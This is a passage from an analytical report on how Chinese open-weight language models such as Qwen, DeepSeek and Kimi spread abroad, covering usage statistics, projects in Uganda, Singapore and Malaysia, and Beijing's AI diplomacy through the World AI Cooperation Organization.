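Different companies lead in tokens than in downloads. DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the tokens in January 2026, and Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had 27.2 percent. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released only in December. Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads. That holds for countries, but a ranking of companies by downloads would have missed Xiaomi's rise. DeepSeek had only a fraction of Qwen's downloads but looks far more important when usage is measured in tokens.

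Unlike typical AI users, OpenRouter's customers are largely developers who pay by the token and can change models with a small edit to their code, so they respond quickly to a new release or a lower price. Because the platform counts tokens, a few customers whose programs use many of them can outweigh thousands of occasional users. Xiaomi's jump from nothing to more than a quarter of all tokens within about a month could reflect broad enthusiasm, a cheap offer or one popular application.

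OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the ways people use Chinese models. They exclude a ministry running DeepSeek on its own servers, a customer of Alibaba's cloud, and someone chatting in DeepSeek's app. Counting only the ten busiest models leaves out further use. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Meta model was still in the top ten. The same cut-off may understate Qwen's share, since its users are spread over dozens of models.

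### Use in scientific research

Scientists usually report which model they used in journal articles and preprints, whether it is open or closed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) uses these reports to provide the most useful comparison of open and closed model use. It searches the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models and keeps the articles whose authors actually used one.

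Searching papers for model names overcounts use. "Solar" is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun, and many papers mention GPT only as background. Dunivin trained one program to recognise when an ambiguous word means a model, and another to separate use from mention. A third removed statements disclosing that ChatGPT helped with the writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, itself a Chinese open model, labelled the training examples after Dunivin had checked its accuracy against passages coded by hand. The program that detects use agreed with those labels 89 percent of the time. The resulting set contains 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

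Dunivin separates papers that use several model families from those that use only one. Papers that use several are often comparisons, and their authors include Qwen because the comparison would look incomplete without it. In the 40 percent of papers that use a single family, the authors had to choose one. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent of these choices in 2023 to 44.2 percent in the first half of 2026, when open-weight families reached 44.0 percent. Qwen made up half of the open-weight share. Llama fell from 12.0 percent of all choices in 2025 to 8.6 percent, and DeepSeek had 3.0 percent.

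The breakdown by country is cruder. Dunivin sorted the papers by whether the first or last author worked at an institution in China. After adjustment for research field and date, 37.1 percent of papers from Chinese institutions relied on a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. The share was 15.4 percent for papers by authors with Chinese names at institutions elsewhere, and 9.2 percent for papers with no visible link to China, up from 0.3 percent in 2023.

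Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open models from other countries. They would probably have been more likely to do so if their researchers cared mainly about openness. Dunivin concludes that the growing use of open-weight models in science is mostly growing use of particular Chinese model families, helped by price, performance, language and professional networks, although the data cannot separate these causes.

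The gap between China and other countries may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5 percent of the papers that used Qwen in 2026, so the country analysis leaves out most of the newest Qwen research. Among authors without Chinese names, users of open models were also less likely to have a known country than users of closed ones, so the true figure outside China is probably a little above 9.2 percent. That figure still rose from almost nothing to about a tenth in three years among researchers with no evident tie to China, which is the strongest evidence in any of these datasets that Chinese models have spread abroad on their merits.

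### Open models within the whole market

It is easy to mistake a share of open models for a share of the market. In Dunivin's data on papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight choices in 2026, but only about 27 percent of all choices, open and closed. GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together made up 54 percent of all choices. Outside China, the Chinese share of all choices was about 9 percent.

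The 70 percent figures for derivatives and for OpenRouter need the same correction, but the data to make it are missing. Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter figures exclude every token that a closed model processed. Download tables omit the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT and Claude. OpenAI appears only through its gpt-oss models, which are a small part of its business.

Science is probably a favourable setting for open models, because researchers have a special reason to want a model they can archive and rerun, and many have access to university computers. An office worker who needs help with a letter has no such reason or access, so the Chinese share of everyday use outside China may well be lower than 9 percent. However, publication delays make scientific papers understate current use of Chinese models, because a paper from early 2026 often describes work done in 2025, before the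 strongest Chinese models came out.

### Estimates by country, and the Global South

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use by country. It starts with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices (Microsoft, 2026). Each estimate is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). The adjustments matter most where few people own a Windows computer, so the estimates are probably least reliable in the poorest countries.

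By this measure, AI use of any kind is still uncommon in most of Africa. iAfrica, a news site, lists Microsoft's estimates of the share of people using AI in early 2026: about 15 percent in Namibia and Botswana, 14.8 percent in Egypt, 10.1 percent in Nigeria, 8.7 percent in Kenya, and below 8 percent in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. The average for the Global North was 27.5 percent, and the share in the United Arab Emirates was 70.1 percent.

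In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Use had risen sharply in Russia and Iran but stayed low in North America and Europe. The technology site The Decoder reports that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere.

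These are the only aggregate figures that indicate where in the developing world people use a Chinese model, but they don't fully support the headlines based on them. DeepSeek is strongest where American companies restrict their services or governments limit foreign technology, so many of its users there had few alternatives. Belarus and Cuba also have low AI use overall, so half of the market there is a small number of people. The African figure is a multiple, but the level of use it multiplies isn't given. If DeepSeek had a fifth of the AI users in Kenya, they would be less than 2 percent of the working-age population.

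The estimates also cover DeepSeek's chatbot, a service that runs on the company's servers like ChatGPT, rather than its open weights. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was often popular where it came as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. A phone maker's choice of default would have the same effect if DeepSeek had never published its weights. The estimates also would not count a farmer in Uganda who uses a local assistant derived from Qwen as a user of a Chinese model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek's, and it has banned its employees from using DeepSeek.

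The other measures do not show which countries the users are in either. Lambert and Brand sort downloads and derivatives by the country of the company that made the original model, so a download of Qwen adds to the Chinese total whether it comes from Indonesia, California or Shanghai. Their OpenRouter figures also give the origin of the models but not the location of the customers. Dunivin groups a university in Nairobi with one in Boston because neither has a link to China.

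Munga, writing about Africa, faces the same shortage of data. The article cites the worldwide number of Qwen derivatives to show that developers are moving toward Chinese models. That claim may well be right, but the article's evidence for Africa, where Beijing says its models do the most good, consists of press reports and individual examples of who adopted the models and why.

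## Why developers and governments abroad choose Chinese models

The best evidence of why people choose Chinese models comes from individual projects, since download counts measure only uptake. Articles on China's AI influence often cite the same three: a Ugandan translation model, a language model for Southeast Asia and a national system in Malaysia. All three are more complicated than the headlines about them.

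### Uganda: forty languages and a free base model

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, and commercial chatbots handle few of them well. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma et al., 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a non-profit research group in Kampala, built a model to translate most of them. Much of the text it needed was not on the web, so the team scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, digitised dictionaries, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. It then continued training two sizes of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. In 24 of 31 languages, Sunflower translated more accurately than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models tested.

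Akera and colleagues don't say why they started from Qwen, but their results make it unlikely that Qwen was already good at the languages. They scored translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the characters match a human translation. Before any adaptation, Qwen's 32-billion-weight model scored 0.192, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.227 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.161. Sunflower, the model they adapted from Qwen, scored 0.400. Qwen did beat Gemma on BLEU, a measure based on matching words, but with scores of 2.85 and 1.79 out of 100, both models' translations were close to useless. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Qwen averaged 28.2 percent, against about 25 for guessing. An older Gemma model less than a third of Qwen's size averaged 38.0 percent.

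Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, call Qwen a practical choice because it combines low cost with strong performance. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the African technology company Qhala, gives similar reasons for African developers' choices: Chinese models are open, and they are faster and cheaper to train. *美媒:中国AI技术帮助非洲书写未来* (彼得斯, 2026), a Chinese abridgement of an article from the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, includes Gitau's remarks and compares prices per million output tokens, which are about $3.40 for Kimi, $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5. That difference matters to developers who rent a model, but it had little to do with Sunflower, because Sunbird needed weights it could retrain and both American models are closed. Sunbird's alternatives were other open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, which was also free.

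The Chinese state had no visible part in the project. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded it, and it became one of the best-known African successes of a Chinese model. Uganda's government has been Sunbird's partner since 2023 and promotes Sunflower as "the ChatGPT for Uganda".

Sunbird AI used Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, Google's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, released as a preview, handles text and speech in 69 African languages. Munga calls this a switch, but Sunbird AI also lists a newer Sunflower model based on Qwen 3.5. The organization now uses both model families and chooses between them by task.

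### Singapore: one supplier among several

AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Singapore funds it through a S$70 million programme that, according to minister of state Tan Kiat How, is meant to build local skills and regional tools rather than to compete at the frontier (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, 2025). In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version based on Qwen. A typical headline was TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

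Singapore added Qwen to the models it builds SEA-LION on and kept its other suppliers. An earlier SEA-LION used Google's Gemma 2, and Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a fourth-generation model based on Gemma 3. The same generation includes a model based on Qwen and another, in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection, based on the Swiss open model Apertus. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four foundations in all, including Llama.

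AI Singapore's reasons for choosing models have been technical, and they have changed with the models available. William Tjhi, its head of artificial intelligence, explained the earlier choice of Gemma in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. Gemma's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, worked better on the region's languages than other models' did. A poor tokenizer breaks a Burmese or Thai word into many fragments, which makes the model slower and harder to train.

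Qwen's advantages were its broad training data and Alibaba's technical help. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) says that the base model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and that Alibaba gave technical support for the later stages of training. AI Singapore supplied the regional data and tested the model. The Qwen version ranked first on a test of Southeast Asian languages among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights. The Gemma version had come fourth of 55 models on the same test and first in Tamil and Filipino. Both versions run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so size was not one of Qwen's advantages.

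Alibaba gained a prominent customer by helping, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Beijing was involved. The relationship has lasted, and a later AI Singapore model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, uses Qwen 3.6 and has Singaporean state funding. But a programme that maintains versions on several base models can drop one without starting again.

### Malaysia: a national system that lasted two days

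In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that the country would adopt Huawei's Ascend AI chips and use DeepSeek as a "sovereign" language model, meaning one under national control. Two days later the ministry of investment, trade and industry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, quotes Lee Chee Leong of the University of Malaya attributing such reversals partly to ministries not talking to each other.

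Fear of Washington may have contributed. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told the magazine that a signed agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract American attention "in a not-so-positive way". The chips were probably the more sensitive half of the plan, because buying them from Huawei would be hard to hide, while any Malaysian agency could already download DeepSeek without announcing it.

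The Chinese state did play a direct part in another Malaysian project. The government of Guangxi, a province bordering Vietnam, committed 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) to a joint-venture AI centre near Kuala Lumpur with the Malaysian blockchain company Zetrix. If Guangxi spends it all, that will be more than twenty times the budget of Singapore's language-model programme. The centre's showroom features NurAI, a chatbot that Zetrix presents as a collaboration with DeepSeek and as the first AI aligned with Islamic law. Malaysia's deputy prime minister launched NurAI in August 2025, and Zetrix hopes to sell it to government agencies.

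The Malaysian government's own plans still favour American suppliers. Its 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as the main companies building AI infrastructure and training programmes, and mentions no Chinese company. The digital ministry is giving civil servants more of Google's AI products. The Malaysian company YTL AI Labs trained its own model family, Ilmu, on Nvidia chips, but also learns from research published by Chinese labs. Its chief executive, Foong Chee Mun, says open models appeal to governments because they are "something that you can control". Lee thinks Malaysia wants to build two AI ecosystems, one American-led and one Chinese-led, and benefit economically from both.

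### What companies want

Companies talk more about price. Developers in Indonesia think Claude is better but "will always pick the cheapest one", Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 told *The Wire China*. In Africa, the low price attracts small businesses. A *New York Times* report, quoted in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*, describes Chinese models used by Kenyan entrepreneurs for legal and business services, in Nigerian teaching tools for secondary schools, and in Ghanaian chatbots.

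Some users choose Chinese models for their size. "We want the biggest model," said Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at the Malaysian consultancy Entermind AI, who added that Western open-source developers had none to offer. The complaint was fair at the time. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, about fifty times the 31 billion in Google's Gemma 4. American companies have since released stronger open models, and more weights do not guarantee better answers.

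Few companies seem to use only Chinese models. Alteredverse, a Singaporean startup that builds virtual worlds, writes its software with Anthropic's Claude Code and uses Qwen for its characters, because its engineers find that Qwen gives them more personality than Meta's open models do. Its chief executive, Alvin Yap, estimates that half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models and that the other half use only Western ones. Yap also says that Alibaba's cloud cut the company's costs by 70 to 80 percent, so some of the apparent appeal of free models comes from cheap servers.

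Cost also matters in the United States, where customers can afford the closed models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributes the growing American use of Chinese open models to their lower price. It adds that Microsoft was reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted in the United States. That version would send no data to China.

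Low prices alone do not create demand. Paratekno, an Indonesian company that resells Huawei's cloud, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have shown any interest in AI models. An employee of a large Chinese technology company told The Wire China that the company's AI push in Indonesia was about as useful as dropping an ice cube into a hotpot.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 foreign users of American AI learned that Washington could cut off their access. On June 2 the Trump administration issued an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of government testing before release, mainly to find out how well the models could hack. Anthropic then released Fable, which it described as a safer version of its model Mythos, without submitting it. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred every foreign national, including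 Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. FDD gives inconsistent dates for when the controls began, but reports that the department cancelled them after about three weeks of talks with Anthropic. They were gone by July 9.

The controls covered only two models and lasted three weeks, but nobody could have known at the start how long they would last. For a business abroad, three weeks without the model that runs its customer service would be a serious failure. On June 30 the development specialist Wayan Vota, in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026), recommended that African developers use AI they can download, adapt and put on a worker's phone, where it "cannot be turned off by a directive in Washington".

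Vota's reasoning supports open weights from any country, since Washington could not delete a copy of Google's Gemma from a phone in Kampala either. Chinese models gained from the episode mainly because the best open-weight models were Chinese. A customer who uses Kimi through Moonshot's API, or Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, is as exposed to an order from Beijing as Anthropic's customers were to one from Washington.

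Some developers had reached the same conclusion for more ordinary reasons. Crane AI Labs, which makes a small Swahili model, wants software that works in places without internet access. It plans to stay with Gemma, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. The head of Cameroon's IT agency told Semafor (*Token diplomacy*) that the government is using an IBM mainframe to test a small model for civil servants, trained on the government's own data.

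### Who can run the largest models

Downloaded weights protect a user only if the user has a machine that can run them. The table shows how much memory several models need for their weights alone. The last column assumes Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, and weights compressed to half a byte each.

| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes per weight | Memory at half a byte | H200 chips needed |
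|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, Gemma 4 version | 5 billion | 10 GB | 2.5 GB | 1 (or a good phone) |
| SEA-LION v4, Qwen version | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 (or a laptop) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 10 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Sunbird trained its larger Sunflower model on eight H200s, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That is too little even to load the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

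A bank or a large ministry could buy such a machine, but most startups could not, and renting one nearby is often impossible. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) cites Oxford researchers who found almost no AI computing hubs in Africa or Latin America. So a Kenyan company that wants the strongest Chinese model will usually rent it from a host abroad. Open weights still help, because the company can move to another host if one raises its price or shuts it out. But the company still depends on somebody else's servers, and often on another government's laws. Only small models offer the full protection that Vota describes, and Google and Meta have good alternatives to Chinese models of that size.

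### How hard it is to leave

Munga thinks African developers are choosing Chinese products rather than siding with China, and could choose differently if American companies offered something competitive. If so, the customers China gains through its models will leave for a better product. Lu and Winter-Levy see more danger of lasting dependence. They argue that leaving an established supplier takes new infrastructure, new software and newly trained staff, so whoever arrives first may keep the market for a long time.

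For a small team that adapts open models, the evidence favours Munga. The main stage of training for the larger Sunflower took about eight hours on eight chips, or 64 chip-hours, which comes to $256 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Moving to another base model would cost more than that, because Akera and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the training settings, and a new base would need new trials, further tuning and another round of checks by native speakers. But the recordings, scanned books and translations took the most work, and Sunbird can use them with any model.

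What the team would gain or lose depends on the replacement:

- Gemma is the easiest move for language work. It comes in small sizes, handles speech, and in its fourth version has the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen 3.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss is free to adapt as well, but the 20-billion-weight version did worse than Qwen and Gemma in Ugandan languages, so it would need more training.
- Nvidia's Nemotron models would run on the Nvidia chips that Sunbird and YTL already use. The team would still have to test how well they handle its languages.
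- Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American open model but still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a user who wants the best open model would give up some quality.

The choice of models is also widening. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single graphics card and handles tasks such as managing a calendar, according to The Business Times' *Meta releases scaled-down AI model that consumers can use at home* (2026). In October the startup Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agents. Reflection says Beam costs less than many competing models, and it reportedly performs about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hard reasoning tests (The Business Times, *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings*, 2026).

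A government has more to replace than a developer does when it switches models. If a ministry runs DeepSeek on Nvidia servers, it can load Ergo or gpt-oss on the same machines, though it would have to repeat its security review, test every service that uses the model and retrain some staff. If Malaysia had gone ahead with Huawei's Ascend chips, a later move to an American model would probably have meant adapting that model to the chips or buying new hardware. Lu and Winter-Levy's argument is strongest here, and it is mostly about chips and cloud services. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 cloud zones in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A customer that keeps its data and software in one of the Chinese companies' zones has a reason to stay that is unrelated to open weights.

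Lu and Winter-Levy want users abroad to be tied to American companies instead. One advantage they list for American cloud services is that Washington can restrict access when it needs to. After June 2026, a foreign government would probably see that as a reason not to buy them.

Habit could also keep people using Chinese models, but there is little sign of this so far. 彼得斯 expects young Africans who train in China to come home knowing how to use Chinese models, and Gitau says Chinese smartphones spread through Africa in a similar way. But Gitau also says Africa has no Chinese or non-Chinese ecosystem, only the best tools for the job. Alibaba has offered Indonesian university staff free Qwen training and usage credits. But Damar Juniarto, an AI researcher who has worked with students at ten universities there, found none who used Qwen or DeepSeek every day. They mostly used ChatGPT.

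If China alone stopped publishing weights, a team like Sunbird could easily build its next model on Gemma instead. A ministry with Huawei chips would probably keep using its old copy of DeepSeek, at least until it had to replace the chips.

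## How the Chinese government builds diplomacy and standards on the models

The Chinese government has tried to gain influence from open-weight models, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot decide which weights to publish and developers abroad choose which to use. Its diplomats offer AI help to developing countries and have founded an international organisation in Shanghai. The government also wants more say over technical standards, and some Chinese scholars expect countries that rely on Chinese models to accept Chinese standards too. So far, the diplomacy has produced a treaty and a list of promises, while the influence over standards is mostly a prediction.

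### What Beijing says about open source

Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, well before Chinese open models led in downloads. In the passage that Cheung and Wang quote, Beijing called for working with developing countries and helping them close the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. A few weeks later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. In 2024 China published a plan for building AI skills in poorer countries and sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the same subject, which passed by consensus.

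By July 2025 Chinese officials could cite DeepSeek's R1 as a success. At that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and said that China promoted open source and was willing to work on it with other countries, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", according to the text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which called for a thriving open-source ecosystem at home and for help to the Global South.

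Xi gave the conference's keynote address in person for the first time on July 17, 2026. According to the official *Full text* (2026), he urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said that China was committed to providing international public goods relating to AI. His examples were the UN resolution, the 2024 plan, a programme of international cooperation and the new organisation, but no models. He did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their weights, so if Beijing later restricted releases, it would contradict the spirit of the speech but break no specific pledge.

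State media and academics make the link between public goods and models more directly. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot keep anyone from using it. Published weights nearly meet this definition, because a Kenyan team's use of Qwen leaves no less for an Indonesian team, and Alibaba cannot take back either team's copy. The definition fits the newest large models less well, since Moonshot requires big hosting companies to sign an agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3. Users also need chips and electricity, which are not public goods.

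### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal for WAICO led to a treaty a year later. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states among the founders. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, though the term fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

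Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that six more countries signed on July 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Georgia. By November 9 there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

The treaty gives WAICO a broad remit and modest powers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include:

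- running a platform that matches members' needs with what other members can supply
- cooperating on training and other capacity-building
- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint work on an open-source ecosystem
- working with the UN and other international organisations.

The list does not include the power to inspect companies, license models or issue fines. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still write binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies might find them hard to ignore. By this account, the UN's own discussions of AI cannot produce binding law, so an organisation with a finished text would have a chance to fill that gap.

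A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must be present. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision if nobody abstained. (Magliveras gives 13 votes as enough for the original 29 members, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.) Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China, so the other members could outvote it, at least on paper. But China supplies the headquarters and did most of the work of creating the body.

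Members will pay annual dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of countries and a further class for the least developed. The treaty leaves the amounts to the Council. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and, if the Council approves, accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. These rules would let Alibaba or Huawei help pay for an organisation that coordinates technical standards.

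WAICO has done little since July except gather signatures and approvals. The treaty takes effect after three countries ratify it. China's legislature did so on November 6, according to the decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government had accepted the treaty by November 18, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance normally counts as ratification, which brings the total to two. When Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun briefed reporters on November 9, the organisation was not yet running.

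The low threshold is also a risk, because if only three countries had ratified, two of them could meet and take decisions in the name of a world organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future would be in doubt if ratifications stayed that few. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies have not been especially successful. Schaefer thinks this offer is more attractive than most, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions that others built, but wants to see a wider range of countries sign before calling it a success. The nine countries that joined after the first ceremony have not widened the range much.

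### Promises, money and results

In July, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also offered to open centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

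The training offer is small for its audience, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if China spread them evenly over about 130 developing countries. A seminar place may mean anything from a week of lectures to serious engineering instruction. Eight places could matter to a small health ministry if they trained engineers well, but probably not if they were study tours for officials.

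In September, at the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI zone, a cloud platform for digital industry and an alliance for training engineers. CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026) describes the zone as a community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training. Khalid's opinion article *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* (2026) calls the cloud platform the most important part of the package but the least likely to arrive on time, because most members lack the chips, cooling and power to run a model for millions of people. The summit's joint declaration did not mention making models free to download and adapt. India, the host, has ambitions for its own models.

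| What China offers | Announced | Funded | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | By members' dues, in amounts the Council will set | 38 founding members; approval by China and Russia |
| 5,000 training places | July 2026 | Xi named no sum | No figure in the foreign ministry's November statement |
| Centres with six regional groups | July 2026 | Xi named no sum | No figure in the November statement |
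| MAZU for 30 countries | July 2026 | Xi named no sum | No figure in the November statement |
| BRICS zone, cloud platform and training alliance | September 2026 | Khalid mentions no sum | Still proposals when Khalid wrote, days after the summit |
| Weights of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models | By each company, model by model | By the companies and their investors | Anyone can download them |

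The models are the only item on the list already in wide use, and the government did not make them. This helps explain why officials mention open source so often, but it also makes Beijing's diplomacy dependent on companies with their own reasons for publishing. The government's own offers may still produce results, since four or five months is a short time to set up a training programme. Khalid sensibly suggests judging them by whether they provide computing time and train classes of engineers, or only produce memoranda.

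### The comparison with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), the development bank that China launched a decade ago. They argue that in both cases Beijing created an institution with resources for developing countries before Washington or anyone else offered an alternative. WAICO mainly offers access to models rather than the finance the bank provided, and in their view China has already handed over the benefits.

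That last point weakens the comparison. A bank can choose its borrowers and attach conditions to its loans, so a government that wants the money has a reason to join and cooperate. But governments can use Qwen without joining WAICO, and Beijing can't stop American companies from downloading it. Models may still help by making China look like a competent partner, and Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI rules would lack traction without them. It is hard to tell how much they helped, because Li proposed the organisation a year before Kimi K3 came out and governments negotiated the treaty in the months between. Some may have signed for good relations with China, or because, as Guterres said at the conference, every nation needs "a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

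The two institutions also attracted different members. Britain, Germany, France and Australia were among the AIIB's 57 founders, although Washington had discouraged its allies from joining. WAICO's first 29 signatories included no comparable group, and Magliveras expects that the European Union and others with their own AI rules will stay out. This is a serious gap for an organisation that hopes to set world standards, because the absent countries include many of the richest customers for AI.

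It is too early to judge WAICO by its lack of projects, since Li proposed it less than a year and a half ago. The AIIB approved its first projects, totaling $509 million, in June 2016, almost three years after China announced the bank, according to ChinaFile's *China-Led Development Bank Careful to Cooperate with Critics* (2016).

The bank's accounts also make it possible to check whether promised money arrives and is committed to projects, which nobody can yet do for WAICO. In November 2026 the bank's members announced $83.5 million for a fund that helps prepare projects, bringing total contributions and pledges to about $213 million. The fund had received $129 million by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *AIIB Members Announce $83.5 Million in Project Preparation Special Fund Commitments* (2026). Subtracting the new pledges from the total leaves about the same figure, so members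 had apparently paid nearly everything they had promised before. The fund had approved $110 million in grants for 45 projects.

The AIIB's early record also suggests that Chinese institutions may not spread Chinese rules. Three of its first four projects were joint loans with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. As a new lender that wanted a good credit rating and European members, the AIIB had strong reasons to follow established practice. China gained standing by running a respectable bank largely within rules that others had written.

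### How a popular model could set a standard

Xi praised open source and called for countries to align their technical standards in the same speech, and the WAICO treaty lists both goals among the organisation's functions. Jin and colleagues found the two goals paired in earlier policy documents too, so Beijing clearly wants both. Whether open source leads to aligned standards depends on a series of steps, several of which may fail.

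Suppose a health ministry builds an advice service on Qwen. Its engineers write software that relies on Qwen's format for marking up conversations and requesting outside tools. They store the weights in a particular file format, buy chips that run the model well, and write tests to check that each new version still gives safe advice. Companies that want to sell to the ministry then make compatible products, and a neighbouring ministry copies the system to save money. If enough others do the same, the conventions become a de facto standard. Delegates to ISO, the IEC or the ITU may then propose making them a formal standard, and countries whose companies already follow them have a reason to agree. PDF took roughly this path: Adobe published the format in 1993, and ISO adopted it as a standard in 2008, when it was already widely used in offices.

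The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argued explicitly for this kind of influence in a Chinese journal in June 2026. As Cheung and Wang quote them, they describe high-performing open weights as a digital public good and expect countries that receive them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and think it is more lasting and persuasive than promoting rules alone. They add that Washington would struggle to stop it, because American law does not restrict weights that anyone can already download.

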